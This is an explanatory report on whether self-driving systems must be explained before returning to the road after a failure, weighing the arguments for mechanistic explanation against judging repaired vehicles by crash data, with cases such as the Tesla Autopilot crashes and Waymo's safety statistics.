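# Whether self-driving AI must be understood before it returns to the road after a failure

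## How a self-driving system decides, and what returning to the road involves

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that do the whole driving task without a human driver, within set conditions. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven more than 200 million miles this way by August 2026, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Vehicles that drive this much sometimes hit things, stop where they should not, or brake when nothing is in the way. After such a failure, the maker usually changes the software, and someone has to decide whether the changed vehicle may drive again.

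People disagree about what that person needs to know first. Part of the disagreement is about how much anyone can know about why the vehicle failed, which depends on how engineers built the software.

### One decision in a modular system

In an invented scene, a car is travelling at 40 km/h, about 11 metres per second, on a city street when a woman steps off the kerb 30 metres ahead. A modular system handles the scene in separate stages, each passing its result to the next.

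A self-driving car uses cameras to detect colour and signs, lidar (ranging by laser) to measure shape and distance, and radar to measure speed. A perception stage turns the sensor data into a list of objects, such as "pedestrian, 30 m ahead, 3 m right of the car's path, walking left at 1.4 m/s". A localization stage places the car on a map. A prediction stage estimates what each object will do, for example giving an 85% chance that the pedestrian keeps walking and a 15% chance that she stops. According to The Robot Report, the software of Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, usually predicts about eight seconds ahead and updates its predictions every tenth of a second. If the pedestrian keeps walking, she will reach the car's path in about two seconds, and the car will reach her crossing point in under three. The planning stage compares possible paths, taking into account the probability of each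 prediction, and picks one in which the car brakes at 3 m/s² and stops in about 21 metres. A control stage converts this plan into brake pressure.

Now suppose the car did not brake. An investigator can check the log stage by stage. If the object list has no pedestrian, the fault is in perception or the sensors. If the list includes her but the prediction has her standing still, the fault is in prediction. If both were right and the chosen path still kept the car at the same speed, the fault is in the planner. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) names this traceability as the advantage of the modular design, but also notes that errors accumulate from one stage to the next. A small error in the woman's position becomes a larger one in her predicted path, and nothing in the planner's input flags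 the error.

The log can establish that the perception stage missed her but not why, because that stage is usually a trained neural network and the reason lies inside it. MIT Technology Review's *If a Driverless Car Goes Bad We May Never Know Why* made this point in 2016, after a Tesla running the company's Autopilot driver assistance struck a truck in Florida that the software had failed to spot. When such a network misrecognises an object, it may be hard, though not impossible, to find out which feature of the image led to the error. In a modular system, an investigator can therefore see what one stage passed to the next much more easily than how that stage produced it.

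### The same decision in an end-to-end system

An end-to-end system replaces the chain of stages with one trained network, or several trained together, that maps sensor data to a driving plan. Camera images enter as numbers, which layers of arithmetic transform into a path or a pair of commands. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Tesla's head of AI, Elluswamy (2026), gave the example of seven cameras and thirty seconds of history, which make roughly two billion units of input. The network must reduce these to two, the next steering command and the next acceleration. The woman at the kerb has to change the numbers somewhere in the network for the car to brake for her, but the design does not require the label "pedestrian" to appear next to a position at any point.

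An investigator examining a bare system of this kind would have the camera footage as input, the braking command (or its absence) as output, and very many unlabelled numbers in between.

Developers usually have the network output more than its driving decision. Elluswamy said that Tesla's network also outputs vehicles, traffic lights, road boundaries, a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene and reasoning in ordinary language, and that engineers use these for debugging. If the car parks too close to another, they can check whether the reconstruction had the geometry wrong. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, Alpamayo 2 Super, a driving model from the chipmaker NVIDIA, produces five outputs: a planned trajectory, a written trace of causes, a statement of driving intent, automatic labels for training and validation, and answers tied to regions of the camera image. For the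 woman at the kerb, the trace might read "pedestrian entering lane, slow down".

This looks a lot like the modular log, but it differs in a way that matters after a crash. In a strictly modular system, the planner works from the object list, so it cannot brake for a pedestrian missing from the list. In an end-to-end network, the object list may be a side output, computed from the same internal numbers as the braking command but not used to produce it. The display could then include the woman even if the braking depended on something else, and investigators could find this out only by experimenting on the network.

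Elluswamy favours this design, though he grants that modular systems are easier to debug. He argues that their performance has a low ceiling because information is lost at the boundaries between stages. He also thinks that nobody can write down every driving trade-off in advance. For example, a written rule would usually keep the car out of the oncoming lane, but when that lane is empty, using it to go round a large puddle is the better choice. Atakishiyev and colleagues see a related benefit in training every intermediate step for the final driving task, whereas a modular system tunes each stage for its own task.

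### What training does

The driving policy is the part of an ADS that turns what the system senses into a planned path, or into steering and braking. Programmers don't write rules such as "brake for a woman stepping off the kerb" into a trained policy.

Developers train policies in two main ways. In imitation learning, the network receives a recorded scene and outputs an action. An algorithm measures the gap between that action and what an expert driver did, adjusts the network's weights slightly to narrow the gap, and repeats this over a very large number of scenes. In reinforcement learning, the policy acts, often in a simulator, and receives a reward *r* after each step, which is high for good driving and low or negative for a collision. Training favours actions with a high total future reward, *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …, where γ is at most 1 and can make later rewards count for less.

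Programmers choose the network's layout, data and reward. Training then sets the weights, which determine how the car responds to pedestrians. A trained network has millions of these weights, and they don't leave a chain of reasoning that a person could follow. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) contrasts such networks with older symbolic AI, which often left one.

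An engineer can correct a faulty line in hand-written software, but repairing a trained policy often means adding data and training again, which changes weights that also govern the car's behaviour everywhere else. Atakishiyev and colleagues note from earlier work that two training runs on the same data may give different results. Elluswamy called the danger that fixing one thing breaks another a "whack-a-mole problem", and his answer is a network large enough to learn all the cases together, with heavy testing before release. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a similar routine. An automated critic flags poor driving in the fleet's records, the company generates better behaviour for those scenes as training data, a simulator tests the result, and the company releases the new version only after its safety review.

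### Where the companies' designs stood in 2026

Hardly any leading system matched either textbook design, modular or end-to-end. The Israeli supplier Mobileye stayed closest to the modular one. Its *Compound AI* (2025) describes separate models for sensing, planning and acting, together with core safety rules that engineers wrote down so that no network has to learn them. NVIDIA runs a modular, safety-certified perception and planning system alongside an end-to-end one. The Next Web (2026) reported in August that Zoox has a separate collision checker, with its own perception, that can reject a path the main system has planned.

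Waymo's approach falls in between. Its engineers train the whole model end to end, so training can adjust every part to reduce errors in the final plan, but the model also outputs objects, their attributes and the road layout in readable form. A separate onboard layer then checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. In its 2026 lessons, Waymo calls this layer non-negotiable because pure end-to-end networks "run the risk of black box failures". Because the layer is also partly AI, a crash investigator might have to account for two trained systems, the one that proposed the path and the one that approved it.

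Tesla and the London company Wayve are at the end-to-end extreme. In *Wayve courts automakers with AI driving system that learns like humans*, published by Reuters in July 2026, Shirouzu reported that Wayve's system also produces a map of the unfolding traffic situation and identifies safe paths through it. That had not yet satisfied Nissan, a Wayve customer, whose technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, called the system the "most advanced" but said it was "difficult to peer into it and see how it makes decisions". Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, told Reuters he would not call either technology safer than the other.

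Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* points out that Waymo's commercial fleet, like Tesla's, runs on a model trained end to end. For someone investigating a failure, the systems still differ in how much the engineers require the model to write out as it forms a plan, and in whether anything independent checks that plan.

Most of these accounts come from the companies, often in posts that also promote a product, and they can go out of date without notice. Tesla's undated web page *AI & Robotics* describes 48 networks with 1,000 outputs at each time step. Elluswamy's talk instead describes a single large network, and the page is probably older. An investigator would have to establish which design the car was using when it failed.

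### What counts as a return to the road

Returning a vehicle to the road after a failure means lifting a suspension, restriction or pause. People often call this "re-certifying" the vehicle, although many places never issued a certificate. It can happen through several quite different acts.

In the United States, the most common formal step is a recall, in which the maker gives notice of a safety defect and repairs it. For an automated driving system (ADS), the repair is often a software update. In July 2026, Zoox filed a defect report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, stating that its driving software may not detect and respond to heavy smoke in certain situations, particularly at active emergency scenes (NHTSA, 2026). Zoox put the number of affected units at 105. NHTSA's letter of 16 July, *ADS Software May Fail to Detect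 and Respond to Heavy Smoke* (2026), acknowledges the notice and asks Zoox to check that the details are right, but such a letter does not certify that new software works.

Some states, including California, require a permit. If an agency suspends it, the vehicles can return when the agency restores it. In Europe, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before the maker may sell it, and the maker must have the approval amended if it changes the approved software enough. A company that voluntarily stopped its vehicles can decide for itself when to resume. One failure may trigger several of these processes at once, so a maker could finish its recall remedy while its permit in one state was still suspended.

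A return can also be partial. Every ADS has operating conditions, which engineers call its "operational design domain": the roads, speeds, weather and times in which it may drive. When California first let Zoox carry passengers on public roads, in 2023, the permit limited the vehicles to 35 miles an hour and a designated area around the company's headquarters. After a failure, an agency or a company can narrow the operating conditions and widen them again later, for instance by returning vehicles to city streets before freeways.

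### Four levels of understanding

Whoever makes the decision will ask whether anyone understands the failure, and "understand" can mean several things. Suppose a driverless car on a clear road brakes hard just before the shadow of a bridge, and a van hits it from behind. The table lists four different things the car's engineers might know. The example is invented, and the ordering is this report's own and has no standing in any law or standard.

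| Level | Question | Answer for the car that braked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Event record | What did the system sense, predict and plan, and when? | The log has a stationary object 25 m ahead; a tenth of a second later the planner chose full braking. |
| Counterfactual cause | What change would have prevented the failure? | Engineers replay the scene with the shadow removed, and the car drives on. |
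| Mechanism | How did that factor produce the decision inside the software or network? | Part of the camera network responds to dark, sharp-edged patches on asphalt, and it pushed the obstacle score over the braking threshold. |
| Scope of the fault | In which other situations would the same fault cause a failure? | Shadows of road signs and patches of fresh tar, in low sun; not the soft shadows of trees. |

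Answering one of these questions does not answer the next. The event record shows that the system registered an object that was not there, but glare on the lens could have produced the same entry. Once engineers have used the replay to identify the shadow as the cause, they can train the network on thousands of pictures of shadows without finding the part that responded to this one. If they test the new version only at that bridge, it may still brake for fresh tar elsewhere.

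The order isn't strict, though. A team could map the scope of the failure fairly well by driving the car past a few thousand shadows and dark patches, without examining the network's internals.

In one case from Elluswamy's talk, Tesla's software passed too close to a pedestrian walking a dog at night, and the person in the car intervened. Tesla replayed the clip in a simulator with newer driving software, and the car gave the pedestrian more room. This is decent evidence that the newer version handles that scene better. It does not show why the older version drove so close, because a new release can change many things at once. One clip is also weak evidence of how the newer version would handle other pedestrians on other nights.

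There are three positions on how much of this a maker must supply before its vehicles return to the road. The first is that the vehicles should stay off the road until people can explain the mechanism by which the AI makes its decisions. The second is that they should return as soon as driving data show that they are safe, even if no one can explain what went wrong inside the AI. The third is that the maker should have to prove what caused the particular failure and have the repair checked, but that much of the network may stay unexplained.

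## The case for keeping vehicles off the road until their decisions can be explained

The Florida crash of 7 May 2016 illustrates the argument for requiring an explanation. Joshua Brown was travelling at 74 mph (119 km/h) in a Tesla Model S near Williston when a truck turned left across his lane. Tesla's Autopilot was steering and holding the speed. The car did not brake, passed under the semitrailer and lost its roof, and Brown died. Autopilot was a driver-assistance system, not an automated driving system (ADS), so Brown was supposed to be watching the road. But the investigators had extensive data and still could not explain the software's part in the crash, and the same could happen with a driverless car.

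The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that looks for the causes of accidents and does not assign blame, investigated the crash. According to its *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), Tesla gave investigators 53 recorded variables covering the 42 hours before the crash. They used these to work out the car's speed and steering, and found that Brown had touched the wheel for 25 seconds in 37 minutes on Autopilot. For the last 95 seconds, the cruise control registered no vehicle ahead. The stored camera images were unrelated to the crash. Only Tesla had software that could retrieve and interpret the data, so the investigators depended on the company to read it.

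At an NTSB meeting in September 2017, a staff member said the data showed that the system had not detected the truck but were "not sufficient to let us know why". Jack Stilgoe, who studies the governance of new technology at University College London, quoted the remark in his 2018 article *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, published in Issues in Science and Technology.

The NTSB concluded that the system "was not designed to, and did not" identify a truck crossing the car's path. The emergency braking was meant for vehicles ahead in the same lane, and it would brake for an object it could not classify only if both the camera and the radar detected it. The investigators therefore knew what the designers had left out, which roughly indicates the scope of the fault, but they had only a partial record of the event and could not explain the mechanism behind the failure.

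### The argument step by step

Suppose a driverless car fails in a similar way, with no driver to blame. Its makers put it on the road because they believed it would handle roads like this one, and they were wrong. They based that belief on the same tests and the same understanding of the software as their beliefs about everything else the car does, so the failure is a reason to doubt those beliefs too.

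This first step is weaker than it looks, because every company expects some crashes, and a crash doesn't contradict what the makers believed if they predicted its kind and rate. The Florida crash is an awkward example for the same reason. Tesla had advised drivers to use Autopilot only on limited-access roads, but this highway had side roads joining it, so the crash was at least as much evidence about how people used the software as about the software itself. Phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for no obvious reason, fits the argument better. In IEEE Spectrum's 2023 article *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, Missy Cummings, an engineer and former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, described it as a failure that nobody had anticipated. NHTSA had received 758 complaints about it from owners of two Tesla models by May 2022, and Cummings called the cause "still a mystery".

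The second step is that without knowing why the car failed, nobody can say where else it will fail. An engineer who doesn't know why the software missed a trailer can't tell whether it would also miss a white van or a trailer at dusk. Cummings argues more generally that training can't include every situation, so how a network will fail is very hard to predict. A car may behave differently on the same stretch of road at different times of day, possibly because the sun has moved. Stilgoe likewise thinks that people must understand how these algorithms reach decisions to be sure the algorithms can handle unfamiliar inputs.

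The third step concerns the people outside the car. Brown chose to use Autopilot, but the drivers around him had no say. In *Should Tesla's autopilot cars be allowed on public roads following accidents?*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016) wrote that "the rest of us using the roads have not given our consent." He compared carmakers with drug companies, which may not test new products on the general population. The public arguably accepts a new vehicle on the maker's assurance that it is safe. After an unexplained failure, that assurance is less credible, and the maker can't describe the risk it is asking people to bear.

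Finally, the burden of explaining should fall on the operator, because it chose the design, earns the fares, and holds the logs and the network. Bystanders have none of these, and a regulator may not either. The NTSB concluded that nobody can independently analyse or verify the data from such vehicles without the manufacturer's involvement. If a regulator had to prove that a vehicle was still dangerous before stopping it, an operator would benefit from having a system that outsiders couldn't understand, because its cars would return to the road sooner. This seems to be the strongest part of the argument, and it holds even if the earlier steps need qualifying.

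Commercial aviation offers some support for this approach. Stilgoe observes that when an airliner crashes, people expect investigators to work out what went wrong and why, rather than dismissing the crash because planes are safer than cars. He credits such investigations with part of the improvement that made 2017 the first year of the jet age without a death in a commercial passenger jet crash. But air investigators look for the causes of a particular accident, not a general account of how the pilot's brain makes decisions.

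### Who makes the strict demand

In its strongest form, the argument requires the vehicles to stay off the road until the maker can explain the mechanism behind the AI's decisions. Walsh, Stilgoe and Cummings each accept some of the argument's steps, but none of them draws this conclusion. Walsh thought there was a "moral imperative" to get autonomous cars onto the roads as soon as possible, and questioned only whether Autopilot should be there before governments had built a regulatory framework like aviation's. Stilgoe put data-sharing first. Cummings wants permits, oversight and more testing, and calls it irresponsible to demand a ban on AI or even a pause.

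Ian Horrocks, a computer scientist at Oxford, comes closest to making this case. In June 2026, as London prepared for driverless taxis, he wrote in TechRadar's *Self-driving cars aren’t the challenge* that regulators and the public will accept self-driving vehicles only if the makers can "explain exactly why a system behaved the way it did" when a situation was ambiguous. He cited reports that an autonomous vehicle had driven into a taped-off crime scene in Harlesden. But he makes explanation a condition of approval and doesn't discuss returning vehicles to the road after a failure.

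It is arguably more logical to require an explanation at approval, before a vehicle first goes on the road. A network that nobody can explain after a crash was equally opaque before it, and another company's identical network is still on the road only because it has been luckier. Requiring explanations only after a failure relies heavily on the premise that the failure itself destroys the maker's right to be believed.

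Horrocks proposes a supervisory layer of explicit rules and logic that checks each manoeuvre against traffic law and records which rule it applied. He has a commercial interest in this, because he co-founded Oxford Semantic Technologies, and Computer Weekly quotes the company's claim that its RDFox software can trace decisions back to rules. The layer would also explain less than he asks for. It could record that the rules allowed a turn, but not why the network proposed it. And if the perception network in Harlesden had failed to detect the police tape, a rule against crossing it would not have been triggered.

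The strict demand is also much harder to meet for some designs than for others. Route Fifty's *When self-driving cars crash, who’s responsible?* describes deep neural networks as systems whose own developers can never be entirely sure how or why they reach an outcome. If that is right, the strict demand would permanently ban any end-to-end system after one serious failure. A supporter might accept this and tell companies to build something else. The supporter would then have to show that the alternative drives at least as well, which Elluswamy, for one, denies.

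### Weaker demands

Several other proposals also go by the name of explanation or transparency, and ask for a good deal less.

One reason to keep vehicles off the road is to allow an independent investigation, in which someone other than the maker finds out what happened. Tesla cooperated after the Florida crash, and one of its engineers, a former crash investigator, joined the NTSB's team. Stilgoe argues that the public should not have to rely on such goodwill. But an independent investigation can succeed without explaining the network. The NTSB concluded that the crash was probably caused by the truck driver's failure to give way and the inattention of Brown, the Tesla's driver. It listed Autopilot's design, which let Brown disengage from driving for so long, as a contributing factor. The investigation took 16 months. Requiring vehicles to wait for such a report would often mean a long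 suspension, after which the decision might still be unexplained.

Another is a mandatory recorder. Federal rules set a standard format for crash recorders in cars and require 15 measurements, but they don't require carmakers to install one, and Brown's Tesla had no recorder of this kind. The NTSB thought those measurements weren't enough even to establish who or what was controlling an automated vehicle when it crashed. It asked the Department of Transportation to define new ones, and wanted the data to be readily available to its own investigators and to NHTSA.

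Alan Winfield, a roboticist, and Marina Jirotka, a social scientist, have proposed something similar for robots in general, an "ethical black box" that would store sensor data and the relevant internal state of the machine, like a flight recorder. Stilgoe reports that they want data-sharing enforced so that people other than roboticists can learn from accidents. A later proposal from Gregory Falco and colleagues covers everything from cars to robot lawnmowers, according to Stanford HAI's *Should Self-driving Cars and Care-bots all Come with Black Box Recorders?* (2021). They want companies to assess the risks before use, keep an audit trail and publish the recorder data. They don't ask governments to mandate this because they expect insurers, courts and customers to press for it.

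A recorder records what happened, and perhaps enough to replay the scene, but not the mechanism behind the failure. If the Florida car had saved every camera frame and radar return, investigators would have had the exact input the software failed on, but they would still have needed to work out why it failed.

Explainability by design goes further by asking developers to build the system so that people can later find out why it made a decision. Researchers at the University of York want users, developers and regulators to be able to understand what a vehicle has detected, what it has done, what it plans to do, and why. This demand applies even if the vehicle never crashes. The value of these explanations depends on whether they are accurate, and a network can produce a plausible explanation that does not reflect how it reached the decision.

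Finally, some people want explanations for the sake of victims and courts. They tend to present explainable AI as a way to establish who is liable. *Explanations for Lawyers* sets out a research programme to identify which kinds of explanation lawyers need in litigation over autonomous systems. A University of York review finds that existing rules, such as the "right to explanation" in European data protection law, are too general and contain no specific requirements for vehicles.

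Courts may not need a complete account of how software works to judge what it did. Route Fifty gives the example of Trivago, a hotel booking company that an Australian court penalised A$44.7 million in 2022 for misleading customers about room rates. The competition regulator's expert did not have full access to Trivago's ranking algorithm, but still produced compelling evidence that its behaviour was inconsistent with the "best price" the company advertised. The work was probably expensive, and a crash involving a perception network may be harder to reconstruct than a list of hotel offers.

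A person could support all of these weaker demands and still let the vehicles drive in the meantime.

### Is it enough to know the scope of the fault?

The second step of the argument infers that if nobody knows why a system failed, nobody knows where else it will fail. The Florida case is a counterexample. NHTSA tested a Model S and a Mercedes on a track, and the NTSB reports that the Tesla's braking avoided most rear-end crashes in these tests, but that neither car responded effectively to vehicles crossing its path. NHTSA had identified an important type of situation in which the braking fails, without explaining what happened within the software. It also found no defect, because none of the manufacturers it contacted had designed the emergency braking in their cars up to model year 2016 for crossing traffic.

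The NTSB's recommendation relied on the same kind of knowledge. The agency asked manufacturers to restrict these systems to the conditions they were designed for, which for Autopilot could mean limited-access roads. That restriction would have prevented Autopilot from running on Brown's road, regardless of why the software missed the trailer.

Tesla's update of September 2016 warned inattentive drivers sooner, but left Autopilot available on any road with adequate lane markings. On 1 March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot hit a semitrailer crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida, at 69 mph. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, neither the collision warning nor the emergency braking activated, and the driver died. The car was a newer model than the one in the earlier crash, so the similarity does not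 prove that the same fault caused both. But 34 side roads and driveways met that five-mile stretch of highway, and the NTSB had already warned in 2017 about using Autopilot where traffic crosses. Limiting where Autopilot could run would have kept it off this road without any explanation of the software.

Supporters of the strict demand can reasonably reply that "crossing traffic" was an easy category to find because the designers had never tried to cover it. When a system fails at something it is supposed to handle, testers don't know what category the failure belongs to. Suppose seven factors might matter: the trailer's colour, height and angle, the sun, the background, the slope of the road and the car's speed. With ten values for each, there are ten million combinations, even without other traffic. Testers have to guess which factors to vary, and an explanation of the failure would help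 them choose.

A crash in March 2023 shows how an explanation can guide testing. A robotaxi from Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, ran into the back of an articulated bus, which surprised experts because the car had lidar, radar and cameras. As Cummings recounts, Cruise attributed the crash to a model that estimated where the back of the bus would be from the dimensions of a normal bus and rejected the lidar's correct detection. If this is right, even a thousand tests with ordinary buses might not have revealed the fault, but engineers who know the cause can test other vehicles that bend in the middle and other scenes in which the software overrides the lidar.

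Explanations are useful, probably very useful, for finding the scope of a fault. That doesn't make them necessary, or mean that they have to cover the AI's decisions in general. Cruise described one bad assumption and one bad way of resolving a conflict between sensors, and the rest of the driving software could stay as opaque as before. An explanation also doesn't settle the scope by itself, as in the example of the car that braked for a shadow. If the explanation is wrong, engineers will test the wrong things and stop too early.

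Testing without an explanation can also stop too early, as Waymo found when some of its vehicles repeated a failure after a repair. This suggests that a more defensible version of the second step would require the maker to show the scope of the fault by whatever combination of explanation and testing works. If the maker can't do so because the failure has no discernible pattern and nobody can say what produced it, the case for keeping the vehicles parked is strong. Phantom braking, as Cummings described it in 2023, was close to this. Even then, limiting the vehicles to narrower operating conditions might be an alternative to a full suspension, but only if the maker had evidence that the fault did not occur under those conditions.

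The appeal to consent doesn't justify the strict demand either. Most road users have never individually agreed to share the road with any particular driver, human or AI. They consent, if at all, through legislatures and regulators, and a regulator could knowingly accept a vehicle that nobody can fully explain. Walsh's comparison with medicines supports this. Drug regulators rely heavily on trials, and have approved drugs such as lithium for bipolar disorder without a full account of how they work. Stilgoe reports that the philosophers David Danks and Alex John London propose a similar system for self-driving cars, with systematic tests before release and continuous monitoring afterwards.

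### Human drivers can't fully explain themselves either

Another objection is that nobody applies the strict demand to people. A driver who crashes may lose their licence for a while, but no one asks them to explain how their brain produced the mistake, and they probably couldn't. After the Florida crash, the NTSB could not determine why Brown had stopped paying attention.

Brown was dead, but survivors' accounts can be unreliable too. The truck driver in the Delray Beach crash told investigators that he had pulled out partly because a car in the right lane seemed to flicker its lights, which he took to mean it would slow down for him. That car was the Tesla, and the NTSB found from its log that the headlights had stayed on low beam for at least 45 seconds before the crash. The driver may have been sincere, but his explanation was a poor guide to what had happened.

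The usual argument is that one person's error stays with that person, whereas every vehicle running the same software shares its faults. In a hypothetical example, a particular difficult situation arises once in a million miles, and a robotaxi fleet drives 150 million miles a year, so the fleet encounters it 150 times. About 12,500 people driving 12,000 miles each would encounter it equally often. If one in twenty of them would handle it wrongly, there would be seven or eight failures, compared with up to 150 if the software handles it wrongly.

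This difference justifies asking more of an operator after a crash than of a human driver. People also share weaknesses, such as tiredness and drunkenness, but these are familiar, and other road users have some idea of what to expect.

Still, the shared software makes investigation easier. Engineers can run a copy of it through the same scene a thousand times, changing the light slightly each time, which they can't do with a human driver. What they learn applies to every vehicle running that version, and a single repair can reach the whole fleet. The number of repeated failures also depends on how far the fleet drives. If the operator in the example first returned one vehicle in a hundred, the fleet would meet the awkward scene once or twice in a year. That would limit the harm from a fault nobody had found, but the fault would also take longer to show up in the driving data.

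## The case for judging a repaired vehicle by how it drives

The second position is that driving data should decide when a vehicle returns to the road. Its supporters argue that it makes no difference to people injured by cars whether anyone can explain the software. If a self-driving vehicle crashes less often than the human drivers who would replace it, keeping it parked because no one can do so leads to more injuries.

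In *Can we test robocars the way we tested regular cars?* (2017), Brad Templeton, a software developer who has long written about self-driving cars, compared two imaginary systems. Engineers can explain the first, which has a safety incident every 100,000 miles, but nobody can explain the second, which has one every 150,000 miles. Templeton thought a law requiring the explainable system would be "insane". Over 150 million miles, it would mean 1,500 incidents instead of 1,000.

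Templeton conceded that engineers can make sure the unexplainable system does not repeat a particular error, but can't be sure they have removed other errors very close to it. This matters more after a failure than at a first approval, because a regulator considering a return is worried about those neighbouring errors. Explanations could also speed up later improvements. If they helped engineers to lengthen the distance between incidents by 20% a year more than their rivals could, the explainable system would catch up in a little over two years. Templeton was unsure whether explanations would help in this way, and he had no figures.

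Slotkin (2026), a neurosurgeon, applies the argument to public reactions in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*. He describes a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 that put out traffic signals across a third of the city. Waymo's cars treated the dead signals as four-way stops and sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation, but the requests came faster than the staff could answer them, and cars stood waiting at junctions. Nobody was hurt, but a city supervisor called for a hearing. Slotkin notes that about 115 Americans die on an average day in crashes involving human drivers. He argues that holding self-driving cars to a stricter standard than human drivers leads to more deaths by slowing the adoption of safer cars.

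The comparison has to use crash rates, because Americans drive nearly nine billion miles a day and Waymo's fleet drives well under one million. Waymo's own figures imply about three fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers would have. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) gives an estimate of two million miles a week for Waymo's fleet. At that rate, a four-week suspension could lead to about 25 more injury crashes. That number is probably too high, because robotaxis drive some of their miles empty, and nobody would drive those miles if the fleet stopped. Restricting the cars to city streets would also lead to fewer additional crashes than suspending them entirely.

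### Medicine uses treatments that nobody can explain

Medicine offers a precedent for accepting something because it works. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, London (2019) argues that AI that assists doctors should not have to be explainable. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and researchers still can't explain why lithium stabilises mood. Some treatments based on a causal theory later turned out to be wrong. London concludes that rigorous tests are often more reliable than the theories meant to explain their results. If the same is true of cars, a regulator should trust many well-designed test drives over an engineer's persuasive account of a crash.

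*Black-box assisted medical decisions* argues that doctors should avoid straightforward uses of opaque AI, but calls London's point the best objection to that view. One reply, from *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, is that medicine does demand some knowledge of how complex tools work inside. Only specialists may operate radiography machines, for example, because the machines can fail in ways the operator needs to control. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reports another reply, that drug trial results usually carry over to ordinary use, whereas a trained model may perform much worse in another hospital in the same city.

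The reply about trials seems the stronger one for cars. A lithium tablet contains the same active ingredient as the tablets in the original trials, but driving software changes with every release, and the cars keep entering new cities. The analogy would be closer if a drug company kept changing its formula while citing the first trial. Drug trials also randomly assign patients to treatments, but nobody randomly assigns journeys to robotaxis and human drivers.

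Aspirin's history supports both sides. It had a good long-term record in adults, but in the early 1980s researchers linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous illness in children recovering from viral infections. An average over all patients would have hidden that risk. Health authorities advised against giving aspirin to children without waiting to learn the mechanism, and adults kept taking it. Similarly, a regulator can bar a robotaxi from freeways but leave it on city streets.

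### Waymo's crash figures and an independent check

Waymo has published far more data about its driving than its competitors have. In a release of 24 September 2026, Waymo (2026) estimated that its cars had prevented 841 injury-causing crashes over 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The data run to the end of June and cover Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

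| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

These rates amount to about 182 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,023, and three serious-injury crashes where they would have had 58.

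Waymo counts its own crashes, regardless of who was at fault, using the reports that companies must file with NHTSA. It compares them with police crash data for everyone driving a passenger vehicle on surface streets in the same areas. The company gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of them are never reported to the police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction would still be about 74%. The figure for serious injuries has no such correction, but it is based on so few crashes that three more would lower the reduction from 95% to 90%.

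The average human driver is arguably a low bar, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones, as well as people in old cars. Infobae reports the criticism that comparing self-driving cars with this average mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which it worked on with the insurer Swiss Re. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Newer equipment therefore seems to explain little of the difference.

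The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports that companies had filed for 2021 to 2024 and kept only the incidents they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. This excluded 78% of them, mostly trivial bumps. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of the remaining crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's crash rate was therefore 68% lower (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%), and its injury crash rate was 81% lower.

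The result varied by city. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, it was 3% higher. The result also depends on which human rate is used for comparison. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues used 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's adjusted human rate is 6.71. The two studies define crashes differently and cover different years, but a fivefold gap is still a reason to treat the exact percentages with caution. Both studies found that Waymo's cars had far fewer injury crashes.

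About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes that set off airbags fell by about as much as injury crashes did.

A regulator could not easily check other companies this way. Teoh and colleagues could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because no other operator published enough mileage data. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, said the results showed that the cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but that current data collection was not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. To use outcomes to decide whether vehicles return, regulators would need every operator to report its miles.

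### How many miles without a failure are enough?

A repaired vehicle starts with no failures on its record. To see how much a clean record proves, suppose that failures happen independently at a constant rate λ per mile. The chance of driving *n* miles without one is e^(−λn), which is 5% when λn is about 3 (−ln 0.05 ≈ 3.0). So if a fleet has driven *n* miles without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n* per mile. At any higher rate, the fleet would have had at least a 95% chance of a failure. The same rule works for days, journeys or test runs.

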